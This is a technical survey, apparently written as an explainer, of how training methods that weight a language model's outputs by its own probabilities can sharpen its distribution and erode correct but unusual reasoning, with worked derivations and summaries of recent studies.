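# Self-likelihood weighting and the narrowing of a model's judgment

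## How a model's own probabilities come to set its training weights

Self-likelihood weighting is any rule for training a language model that gives more training weight to outputs that are already probable under the model, so that they have a stronger influence on its parameters. The term covers a family of methods and is not the name of any one of them. Some of these methods use the probability as an explicit score. In others, it affects the weighting through the sampling or the optimizer, perhaps without the developers intending it. These methods are attractive because human-checked answers are expensive and may not exist for the hardest problems, while a model's probabilities are available at no extra expense whenever it generates text. The concern is that if training keeps favoring what was already probable, policies (models that produce answers) may produce correct but unusual reasoning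 less often, and evaluators (models that score answers, either prompted to judge or trained to output a reward) may score it lower.

### Likelihood, perplexity and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. The probability of a token is called its token likelihood, and the likelihood of a whole answer is the product of its token likelihoods.

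An answer's likelihood is the product of its tokens' likelihoods, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token has likelihood 0.9, a 50-token answer has likelihood 0.0052 and a 100-token answer has likelihood 0.000027, about 194 times smaller, even though the two are equally fluent. A training rule that ranks answers by raw likelihood therefore favors shorter answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observed that a model's answers became shorter when they used the raw product as its reward.

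The usual remedy is the average log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token likelihoods divided by the number of tokens. It is −0.105 for both answers above, despite their different lengths. Perplexity is the exponential of the same number with its sign flipped, here 1.11 for both, and a low perplexity means that the model gave the text's tokens high likelihoods on average. But averaging can hide a single very unlikely token. If 99 tokens of a 100-token answer have likelihood 0.95 and one, perhaps the step the whole solution depends on, has 0.001, the perplexity is 1.13, only slightly above 1.11. Yet the answer's raw likelihood is 950 times lower than it would be if that token also had likelihood 0.95. Whether an answer counts as unlikely can therefore depend on which measure a method uses.

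Entropy describes the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens at a step. It is the sum of −p log p over those tokens, so it is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally probable. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, show why entropy needs to be distinguished from the likelihood of the token that was drawn. Where "essentially" and "basically" would do equally well, entropy is high, and whichever word the text uses gets a fairly low likelihood even though nothing is wrong. Where the distribution has a single sharp peak, a low-likelihood token does depart from the model's prediction.

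### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and pass@k

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written reference answers, and each update raises the log-likelihood of their tokens. Reinforcement learning needs no reference text. The model samples its own answers, called rollouts. A reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable. When the score comes from a check against something outside the model, such as a known numerical answer or a proof assistant, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

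A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of rollouts for one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If the rollouts are all right or all wrong, the group provides no training signal. Many training runs add a KL penalty, which is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, typically the one training started from. A large coefficient keeps the model close to the reference model.

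Two recurring measures of success are pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If a single sample is right with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 in 128, pass@1 is under 1 percent but pass@512 is about 98 percent, so rare correct solutions can determine pass@k at large k while adding little to pass@1.

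### Four places where likelihood enters

A model's own probabilities can set its training weights most directly through the loss. Yu and colleagues write fine-tuning in a general form in which each token's negative log-likelihood gets a weight, and ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight to one. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead set the weight to the token's own probability, a method they call Dynamic Fine-Tuning. A reference token with probability 0.9 then gets ninety times the weight of one with probability 0.01. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning is biased toward improbable reference tokens, because the gradient of −log p contains a factor of 1/p that makes their updates outsized, and that multiplying by p cancels this factor. On this view the method removes a bias rather than adding one, but it still reduces the influence of improbable tokens relative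 to ordinary fine-tuning. Focal loss, an older method that Wu and colleagues use as a contrast, multiplies by a power of (1 − p) and so gives most weight to what the model predicts badly.

Likelihood can also serve as the reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the model's own probabilities, or from agreement among its own answers, with no outside check. He, Zuo and colleagues collect the formulas in use, and the main ones are these:

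| Reward | How to compute it | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the token likelihoods | Predictable answers, short ones above all |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-likelihood per token | Predictable answers of any length |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy per step | Answers with one clear favorite at each step |
| Self-certainty | Average divergence of the next-token distribution from a uniform one | Sharply peaked predictions |
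| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the rollouts, otherwise 0 | Agreement on the result |

The last row differs from the others because a vote depends only on final answers. Two rollouts that reach the same number get the same reward, even if one uses a textbook method and the other a strange one. Voting therefore favors typical answers, and it favors typical reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning tends to produce them.

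A third use of these probabilities is to decide what goes into the training set. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyze a procedure that samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest likelihood and fine-tunes on it. They also study likelihood as a reward, and use the term "sharpening" for the effect of both methods, which is to shift probability toward outputs that the model was already more certain of. Votes can choose labels similarly. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces this approach from self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled answers when the model is in use, to TTRL, which treats the winner of the vote as the correct answer during training. Confidence can also select questions, and *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training on less data, separates this from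 rewarding answers. Choosing a question by the model's uncertainty does not determine which answer will become more probable.

Training can favor outputs that were already likely even when nobody designed it to. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts only valid proofs. The model made 32 attempts per theorem, and every valid proof earned the same reward. They then ranked the attempts at each theorem by their probability under the starting model. Training often raised the probability of valid proofs that were already probable, but almost never did so for the rarest ones. They call this rank bias. Since the GRPO objective contains no such preference, they suspect that the optimizer causes it.

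Sampling adds a simpler obstacle, because a correct proof with probability 1 in 1,000 turns up in only about 3 percent of groups of 32, and a proof that is never sampled cannot be rewarded. Still, being sampled more often is not enough to make an answer more probable. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, with no reward, the expected gradient is zero. Probable answers are sampled more often, but each one changes the model less than a rare answer does, so the effects cancel on average. In their question-answering loop, two ordinary settings, which few people would call weighting schemes, upset that balance: top-p sampling, which drops the least probable tokens at every step, and training on each sampled answer twice, which had the larger effect.

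### Typical or unusual, right or wrong

Here, reasoning is typical if the model gave it a high likelihood before the training in question, compared with other answers to the same question, and unusual if the model gave it a comparatively low one. He, Fried and Welleck used ranks within each group because they found that raw probabilities differed too widely between theorems. The definition also depends on the model, so a proof that is routine for a mathematician can be unusual for a small model, and the reverse. It doesn't measure quality, so typical and unusual reasoning can each be correct or incorrect, which gives four cases.

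| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | More weight helps: the model gives a good answer more reliably | More weight hurts: a common mistake becomes more common |
| Unusual | Less weight hurts: a correct line of reasoning becomes harder to sample | Less weight helps: stray errors disappear |

Self-likelihood weighting helps in two of the cells and hurts in the other two, and average accuracy combines all four. A method can therefore raise pass@1 by removing stray errors while also losing unusual correct answers. The evidence needs to show what happens to the answers in the lower left cell. An evaluator faces the same four cases, with scores in place of sampling probabilities. If it marks down unfamiliar text, it will catch some errors but also penalize some good reasoning.

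### Varied tokens and varied methods

Entropy mostly does not show whether unusual reasoning survives. A model can keep its token entropy high by varying its wording or by making many different mistakes. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that the second problem also affects sequence entropy, which is computed over all complete answers. It treats right and wrong answers alike, and there are vastly more ways to be wrong. They propose counting only the contributions of correct answers, but acknowledge that this measure still mixes how often the model is right with how varied its right answers are. Rewarding token entropy to encourage variety can also fail in practice. In a test reported in *DyJR* (2026), a paper on preserving diversity during reinforcement learning, such a bonus left average accuracy at 29.7 percent, against 29.8 without it, though the test covered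 only one configuration.

Ideally, one would count methods of solution. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, say that two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometry, for example). Two annotators labeled each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80 percent of them, so the definition is usable but imprecise. Standard measures of textual distance matched these labels poorly. Local changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach score as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

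They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on mathematics problems with checked answers. On a test of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 15.19 to 27.81 percent and pass@32 from 60.30 to 64.44 percent. On a separate set of problems that allow several approaches, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct answers fell from 2.302 to 1.786. So pass@k can improve while the range of methods narrows. The count of approaches depends on another language model, which sorted the solutions into groups and matched human labels 85 percent of the time. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses the same kind of sorting during training to give larger updates to correct answers whose strategy few other rollouts share.

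### Where the idea comes from and what people expect of it

Training a model on its own confident predictions is an older idea than language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) trained classifiers on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, adding a penalty on the entropy of the predictions for the unlabeled ones. This makes sense if the classes overlap little, an assumption they stated openly. They also showed that self-training, in which a classifier adopts its own confident guesses as labels, is their method with the penalty's coefficient fixed at one. When they built a problem in which the assumption failed, tuning the coefficient on the labeled examples brought it close to zero, and the method did no harm. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) applied the idea to deep networks by treating the most probable class for each unlabeled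 image as its true label and giving these pseudo-labels more weight as training went on. With 600 labeled handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 8.57 to 5.03 percent. Both methods kept true labels in the loss throughout. Training a language model on intrinsic rewards alone uses no true labels, so it lacks the means by which Grandvalet and Bengio's method could detect that confidence was misleading.

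The optimistic expectation is that such training draws out what a model already contains. Huang and colleagues grant that self-training cannot create information, but they note that finding a model's most likely answer can be computationally very hard, while computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy. A model may therefore contain good answers that it seldom produces, and sharpening would make it produce them more often. The other expectation is that training strengthens a model's habits, including its mistakes. If many rollouts agree on the same error, a reward for agreement reinforces it, a problem that the older literature on pseudo-labels calls confirmation bias.

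These expectations conflict less than they seem to. Both predict that probability will move toward outputs that were already probable, but they differ on whether those outputs are correct. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on confidence-correctness alignment, the degree to which the outputs to which a model assigns more probability are also more often right. In their analysis of where repeated updates lead, sharpening helps when alignment is good and entrenches errors when it is poor. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a study of majority-vote rewards, still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled. Even the more hopeful view, though, offers little reason to expect gains for correct but unusual reasoning. When likelihood is the score, the hidden knowledge that training is meant to recover consists of high-likelihood answers that sampling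 happens to miss. This excludes any correct answer to which the model assigns a low likelihood, however good the alignment is on average.

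## What the mathematics predicts

If the model is simple enough, a little algebra gives the exact effect of most weighting rules. The usual simplification treats each question separately, lets the model assign any set of probabilities to the possible answers, assumes enough samples for averages to be exact, and runs each round of training until the objective cannot improve. Real training meets none of these conditions, but the simple case shows which way each rule shifts the probabilities and how strongly.

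### Weighting a model's own samples

Suppose a model gives answer y the probability p(y). It generates many answers, and training then fits a new distribution q to them, weighting each sampled answer by p(y)^a. An answer appears in proportion to p(y) and has weight p(y)^a each time, so training maximizes the sum over answers of p(y)^(1+a) × log q(y).

Dividing the coefficients p(y)^(1+a) by their total gives a probability distribution t. Apart from a constant factor, the objective is the sum of t(y) log q(y), which equals the negative entropy of t minus the KL divergence KL(t‖q). Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when q equals t. The best q is therefore proportional to p^(1+a).

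If a is zero, the distribution does not change, in line with the zero expected gradient that Sumit and colleagues describe. Any positive a sharpens it. If each new model supplies both the samples and the weights for the next round, the exponent after k rounds is (1+a)^k. If the starting model keeps supplying the weights, each round only adds a to the exponent, so sharpening is slower. With a = 1, the exponents over three rounds are 2, 4 and 8 in the first case and 2, 3 and 4 in the second.

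A model might reach an answer to a question by one of three routes: a wrong one with probability 0.5, a usual correct one with probability 0.3, and an unusual correct one with probability 0.2. With a = 1, one round squares these probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38.

| Route | Start | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.866 | 0.983 |
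| Usual, correct | 0.3 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| Unusual, correct | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

Accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.13 in two rounds. If instead the 0.5 route is correct and the 0.3 route is wrong, the probabilities follow the same path, since the weights don't depend on which answers are right, but accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.89. The unusual correct route still falls to 0.022. At the start, 32 samples would almost certainly include it, but the chance drops to about half after two rounds and about 2 percent after three. Neither pass@1 nor pass@k would show the loss on this question, because the other correct route keeps both high.

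An answer gains probability in a given round exactly when its weight exceeds the average weight, which is the sum of p^(1+a) over all answers. In the example, that average starts at 0.38, so only the 0.5 route gains. The average rises as the distribution concentrates, so a moderately probable answer can gain at first and lose later.

Huang and colleagues analyze a procedure with a similar effect, which keeps only the most likely of N samples. The unusual route gets into the training set only if all N samples use it, which has probability 0.2^N, or 0.0016 for N = 4. The most probable route gets in if any of the four samples uses it, so its share is 0.94. Huang and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the most likely answer as the numbers of questions and samples grow, provided the starting model has enough coverage, meaning that it already gives the high-scoring answers enough probability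 for sampling to find them. When the score is likelihood, the proof guarantees only that the answers are likely. They acknowledge that they tacitly assume the most likely answer is a useful one.

### When accuracy rises

In the second version of the example, accuracy and use of the unusual route changed in opposite directions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an equation that accounts for both changes. The paper calls any measurable property of an answer a trait and gives each answer a score for it. For correctness, the score could be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The trait's new average is then the product of ω and the score, averaged using the old probabilities. Because the new probabilities add up to 1, the average of ω under the old probabilities is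 1. So the change in the trait's average is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of ω and the score.

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It has a second term for traits whose scores change during training, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. For correctness that term is zero, because an update doesn't change whether a given written answer is right. The derivation assumes only that the update gives no probability to answers that had zero probability before it.

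In the second version of the example, the factors in the first round are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. Their covariance with correctness is +0.063, so accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.763. Their covariance with "uses the unusual correct route" is −0.095, so that route drops from 0.2 to 0.105. For a single update, confidence-correctness alignment therefore means precisely that the weights and correctness have a positive covariance over the answers the model currently gives, which makes accuracy rise.

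But the covariance can change sign as training proceeds. Suppose the most probable answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, the correct answer has 0.35, and 25 different errors have 0.01 each. With a = 1, accuracy goes from 0.35 to 0.43, then to 0.37, then to 0.26. The first round helps because it mostly removes the unlikely errors. After that, only the two leading answers are left, and the wrong one is more probable. He and colleagues observed a rise and fall in actual training on intrinsic rewards, and this is one way such a pattern can arise without any change in the reward rule. An early gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that likely answers are right, since it may only show that very unlikely answers are wrong.

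Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" for changes in a trait that the reward does not target. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on four-option arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The covariances they estimated from sampled answers closely tracked the change. The equation converts a known update into a change in a trait, but it does not determine ω, so forecasting the change still requires a model of the update.

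Training on checked answers could likewise make typical reasoning more common because it is more often correct. A model might use typical reasoning in 80 percent of its answers and get 60 percent of those right, and use unusual reasoning in the other 20 percent and get 40 percent of those right. If training removed every wrong answer and kept the correct ones in proportion, typical reasoning would rise from 80 to 86 percent of all answers. Correct answers with unusual reasoning would also rise, from 8 to 14 percent of the total. A decline in unusual reasoning overall therefore does not show that correct unusual reasoning has become rarer.

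### Answers that can be reached in many ways

Whole-answer likelihood is the probability of one particular text, but a correct conclusion often has several derivations, each with many possible wordings. The more ways there are to write an argument, the less probability each one gets.

Suppose six correct routes have probability 0.1 each and one wrong route has 0.4. The model is right 60 percent of the time, but its most likely output is wrong. Weighting by route probability with a = 1 gives each correct route 0.01 and the wrong one 0.16. After dividing by the total of 0.22, the correct routes together have 0.27, so one round reduces accuracy from 60 percent to 27 percent.

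The alternative is to weight each route by the total share of the final answer it reaches. Each correct route then gets 0.1 × 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0.4 × 0.4. The totals are 0.36 for the correct answer and 0.16 for the wrong one, so accuracy rises to 0.69. He et al. derive the corresponding formulas for two rewards in use. With a KL penalty of strength b, a reward equal to the route's probability p multiplies that probability by e^(p/b). EMPO, which groups sampled answers by meaning, uses the whole group's share as the reward instead. For b = 0.5, one fully optimized round takes accuracy in this example to 0.45 with the first reward and 0.69 with the second.

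Weighting by answer share also treats unusual reasoning differently, because every route to the same answer is multiplied by the same factor and their relative proportions stay the same. In the version of the first example where the 0.5 and 0.2 routes are both correct, the unusual route rises from 0.2 to 0.24 after one round and 0.28 after two, whereas weighting by route probability reduced it to 0.022. In the original version, the wrong and correct answers each have a share of 0.5, so the probabilities do not change. The choice of what to count as one output can therefore matter more than the decision to use the model's probabilities. Computing shares requires a way to recognize equivalent answers, which is easy for a number and much harder for a proof or an essay.

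### Rewarding log-likelihood against a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the strength of the KL penalty affects how much the distribution sharpens. Let p₀ be the starting distribution and r(y) a fixed reward. The objective is the average reward under the new distribution q, minus b times the KL divergence of q from p₀. This equals −b times the average under q of log[q / (p₀ e^(r/b))]. Dividing p₀ e^(r/b) by its total gives a probability distribution, and the objective is −b times the KL divergence of q from that distribution, plus a constant. It is therefore largest when q is proportional to p₀ e^(r/b).

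Huang and colleagues study the case where r is the log-likelihood under the frozen starting model. Since e^((log p₀)/b) is p₀^(1/b), the optimum is proportional to p₀^(1+1/b). One round of weighted fitting with a = 1/b gives the same distribution, which concentrates on the single most likely answer as b goes to zero.

If the reward instead comes from the model in training, r changes along with q. The objective is then the average under q of log q − b log q + b log p₀. When b is greater than 1, this equals −(b−1) times the average of log q − (b/(b−1)) log p₀. This again has the form of a KL divergence, so the optimum is p₀ raised to the power b/(b−1), normalized to sum to 1. At b = 1 the two log q terms cancel, leaving the average of log p₀, which is highest when all the probability is on the answer that was most likely at the start. When b is below 1, the remaining log q term is larger when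 entropy is lower, so the optimum is still that single answer.

Training code usually treats the reward as a constant when it computes a gradient, but this doesn't change the expected gradient. Differentiating through the reward would add only the average gradient of log q under q, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

The difference between a frozen and a current reward is large when b is small. The table applies both exponents to the first example, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

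| KL strength b | Exponent with frozen reward | Unusual route | Exponent with current reward | Unusual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.147 | 2 | 0.105 |
| 1.1 | 1.91 | 0.112 | 11 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | No finite exponent | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.050 | No finite exponent | 0 |

Repeated rounds of optimization show where the gap comes from. Each round starts from the same model p₀ and optimizes fully against a fixed reward, which is then recomputed with the new model for the next round. The exponent is 1 + 1/b after the first round, 1 + 1/b + 1/b² after the second, and so on. Huang and colleagues' result is the first round of this series. The series adds up to b/(b−1) if b is above 1, and otherwise grows without limit. If the current model also replaces the penalty's reference after each round, the exponent is multiplied by 1 + 1/b every time and grows without limit for any value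 of b, so a KL penalty can prevent runaway sharpening only if its reference model stays fixed.

The results above use the log-likelihood of the whole answer, but the version that He and colleagues list under trajectory-level entropy divides it by the number of tokens. If all answers have L tokens, the division makes the reward L times smaller, so a penalty of strength b acts like one of strength bL. With 500-token answers, a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 2.5, and the exponent is a mild 1.67. Without the division, the same coefficient would allow complete collapse. With no penalty, which is He and colleagues' default, the division does not prevent collapse, because the reward is then highest for any distribution that gives a single output with certainty.

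### The majority-vote theorem

He et al. prove a convergence result for training on majority votes. In each round, the model generates N answers to a question, and those that reach the most common final answer get a reward of 1, even if they are fewer than half. A KL penalty of strength b measures distance from the current model in each round, so the reference model changes as training proceeds.

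By the general formula, a fully optimized round multiplies the probability of every route to the winning answer by e^(1/b), then divides all probabilities by their new total. If the winning answer has a total share m, each round therefore multiplies its odds, m/(1−m), by e^(1/b). With b = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. When m is close to 1, each round multiplies the remainder 1−m by about e^(−1/b), the geometric rate given in the theorem.

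An actual update covers only part of the distance from m to the fully optimized value, and He et al. call this fraction the step efficiency η. Their main statement is that if the winning answer never changes and its share strictly increases in every round, the share converges to 1 at the rate e^(−1/b).

A share that strictly increases need not converge to 1. For example, a share that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each step half as long as the one before, increases forever without passing 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that η never falls below some positive minimum, and under that assumption the share does converge to 1. As the share nears 1, the remainder is multiplied by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/b)) each round. For b = 1, this factor is 0.94 when η = 0.1 and 0.37 with full updates, so the stated rate applies only to full updates.

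The proof also reverses an inequality. It uses the limiting value of the shrinking factor as an upper bound, but for a given η the factor is above that value in every round. Replacing this bound with the factor at the initial share, with η at its minimum, fixes the argument, so the convergence result still holds.

The assumption of a stable winner is demanding when there are few rollouts. He and colleagues justify it by the law of large numbers, but they usually use only eight rollouts. If two answers have true shares of 0.55 and 0.45, the less common one wins a vote among eight rollouts 26 percent of the time and ties another 26 percent. They tested the assumption by training on each of four mathematics problems separately with 1,024 rollouts, and the winner never changed. Its share began between 7 and 15 percent and reached at least 98.5 percent by step 50. The theorem describes those conditions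 well, but it describes training on a few votes per question less well.

For unusual reasoning, the limit matters more than the rate. In the limit, the model keeps only the routes to the winning answer, in their original proportions. In the example with six correct routes, each ends with probability one sixth. Where the 0.5 and 0.2 routes are both correct, the unusual one ends at 0.29. If the wrong answer wins, the model loses every correct route, both usual and unusual.

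He and colleagues sketch an extension of the argument to other intrinsic rewards. If one answer gets a higher reward than another, a full round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(gap/b), where gap is the difference in reward. When the reward rises with probability, the gap persists or widens, so the more probable answer's lead keeps growing. They note that self-certainty does not fit this pattern, because the model's predictions can also be sharply peaked along an improbable answer. Token-level entropy fits poorly for a similar reason, although they include it in the pattern. All the tokens available at one step share the same next-token distribution, so probable and improbable tokens get the same reward at that step.

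### Demonstrations from outside the model

So far the model has supplied its own training text. When people or another model write the reference answers instead, the calculation needs a second distribution. Let d(v) be the frequency with which token v follows a given stretch of text in the reference answers, and p(v) the model's probability for it. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the sum of d(v) log p(v), which is highest when p = d, so the optimal model reproduces the mixture in the data.

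Wu and colleagues' Dynamic Fine-Tuning weights the gradient of log p by p, which cancels the 1/p and leaves the gradient of p. Its gradient is therefore that of the sum of d(v) p(v), the average probability of the demonstrated tokens. That sum is linear in p, so giving all the probability to the token with the largest d(v) maximizes it.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, derive the same limit differently. They hold the weights fixed during each step and assume that the step reaches its optimum, which makes the new distribution proportional to d × p. After k steps it is proportional to p₀ × d^k. As k grows, the probability concentrates on the most common token in the data, called the mode, provided that the mode is unique and the starting model gives it some probability.

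Suppose the demonstrations continue with token A 60 percent of the time and token B 40 percent, while the model starts with 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. Each step multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so A overtakes B at the sixth step and continues toward 1. Weighting by the model's own confidence thus reverses the model's initial preference and drives B toward 0, even though 40 percent of the demonstrations use it. Ordinary fine-tuning would have brought B to 0.4.

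Token-by-token training converges on the most common next token, which may not lead to the most common complete solution. Suppose 40 percent of demonstrations begin one way and all continue identically, while 60 percent begin another way and then split evenly among three solutions. The most common complete solution, at 40 percent, has the rarer opening, but training still converges on the more common opening. Having several continuations helps an approach at its first step here, whereas it was a disadvantage under whole-answer likelihood.

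If a frozen model supplies the weights, the training target stays fixed. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to d times the frozen model's probability. In the example with A and B, weighting by the starting model gives 0.6 × 0.1 against 0.4 × 0.9, which normalizes to 0.14 for A and 0.86 for B. Both tokens keep some probability, but a token that is common in the data and unusual for the model remains rare. Frozen weights preserve the model's preferences permanently, whereas weights from the current model eventually let the data's majority override them. Which kind of weighting does more harm to correct but unusual reasoning depends on whether the reasoning is unusual for the model or for the people who wrote the demonstrations.

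Hu and colleagues propose giving the frozen model the reference answer when it computes the weights. By Bayes' rule, a token's weight is then its ordinary probability times the ratio of the reference answer's probability after the token to its probability before. An unexpected step that makes the answer much easier to predict can therefore gain a substantial weight. But a token with an ordinary probability of 0.01 must still make the answer ten times more probable to reach a weight of 0.1, which is impossible if the answer's probability was already above 0.1.

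Long stretches of text rarely repeat, which complicates all these limits. At most points in a real dataset, the demonstrations contain only one next token, so the data distribution puts all its probability on that token. Ordinary, dynamic and frozen weighting all have the same optimum there, but they differ in how fast they approach it and in which tokens they favor when updates to shared parameters conflict.

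### Partial updates and shared parameters

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single update rather than the eventual limit of training. It shows that, for that update, using any differentiable loss on a token is equivalent to training toward some target distribution. The target is the model's current prediction minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. For ordinary fine-tuning, the target puts all the probability on the demonstrated token. If the loss on that token is multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1, the target is a mixture of the ordinary fine-tuning target, in proportion w, and the model's current prediction, in proportion 1−w.

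When the weight w is the token's own probability p, the pull on the token's logit is p(1−p), compared with 1−p in ordinary fine-tuning. A token with probability 0.5 gets a pull of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.0099 instead of 0.99. Xie and colleagues point out that the corrective signal vanishes as the probability approaches zero, whether the demonstrated token is a mistake or something the model has yet to learn.

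How much this matters depends on the length of training. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the demonstrations always show the same one, and training takes small gradient steps on the logits alone. Raising the demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many steps with probability weighting as without it. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 128 times as many. The weighted loss has the right limit in both cases, but a training run of ordinary length could end long before the probability has changed noticeably. In practice, the model's initial preferences may therefore determine which demonstrations it learns from, even though the limit that Hu and colleagues derive doesn't depend on those preferences.

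Finite sampling also causes results to differ from the exact calculations. If a batch happens to miss a rare route, a model fitted to that batch can lose the route even without weighting.

Shared parameters are harder to deal with because the equations treat each question separately, so training on one cannot affect another. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small open model, on six mathematics problems, one at a time. They used average log-likelihood as the reward and chose problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. Even so, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. An unusual route could likewise gain probability because it shares steps with probable answers to other questions, or lose probability because training on other questions made those steps less likely.

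Even on a single question, an optimizer's results can differ from the exact solutions. With a reward for valid proofs, the general formula multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, so rare proofs should gain proportionally as much as common ones. The rank bias that He, Fried and Welleck found in their theorem-proving model goes against this prediction.

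## Measurements of whether likely answers are right answers

Whether self-likelihood weighting raises accuracy depends on how likelihood relates to correctness, which researchers can measure without training a model. They sample answers, score them with the model's own probabilities and check which ones are right. These studies make different comparisons, so a result from one provides little evidence about the others.

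A comparison across questions tests whether a model is right more often on the questions it answers more confidently. A comparison across answers tests whether, among several answers to the same question, the right ones are more probable. A comparison across routes measures how unevenly the model spreads its probability over the ways of reaching right answers to one question.

Suppose every answer to an easy question has an average log-likelihood near −0.1 and 90 percent are right, while every answer to a hard question is near −0.5 and 20 percent are right. Confidence then predicts correctness well across questions but not among answers to the same question, so picking the likeliest of several answers wouldn't help. Using confidence as a reward in GRPO wouldn't help either, because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question. Even a strong result across answers to the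 same question wouldn't show what happens to unusual reasoning, because right answers can be likelier than wrong ones on average while a few right ones are less likely than almost all the others. Only the comparison across routes bears directly on those few.

### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

A model's uncertainty about its final answer usually changes as it writes out its reasoning. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) ask when a fall in that uncertainty means progress toward the right answer. They tested sixteen open models on simple arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition algebra problems (the algebra part of MATH).

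For each question the model wrote one chain of reasoning. The researchers cut the chain at regular checkpoints and had the model finish it 16 times from each. The 16 final answers gave an estimate of the answer entropy and of the correct answer's probability. Along each chain, they then correlated the entropy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive coefficient means that the right answer gains probability as entropy falls. A negative one means that the model settles on something else. These are the averages for seven of the models:

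| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
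| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | Fine-tuned and RL-trained | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

Six models were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions on the four benchmarks, and the tuned version had the higher coefficient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Fine-tuning seems to cause the change, because when the researchers trained the base Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, its coefficient on that benchmark went from negative to positive. The coefficient also varied by model family. All four base Gemma and Llama models had negative coefficients on GSM8K and ARC, while both base Qwen2.5 models had positive ones, so findings about Qwen models' confidence may not apply to other families.

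The results for MATH are harder to interpret. Chains were limited to 600 tokens, and the study groups all unreadable answers into a single "no answer" category. If all 16 continuations reach the limit before giving an answer, the measured entropy is zero. Once some of them start reaching the right answer, both entropy and the right answer's probability rise, so a model that is making progress gets a negative coefficient. This could explain part of the −0.77 for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, a model built to reason at length. It is also the only model in the study classed as RL-trained, so the study provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects the relation.

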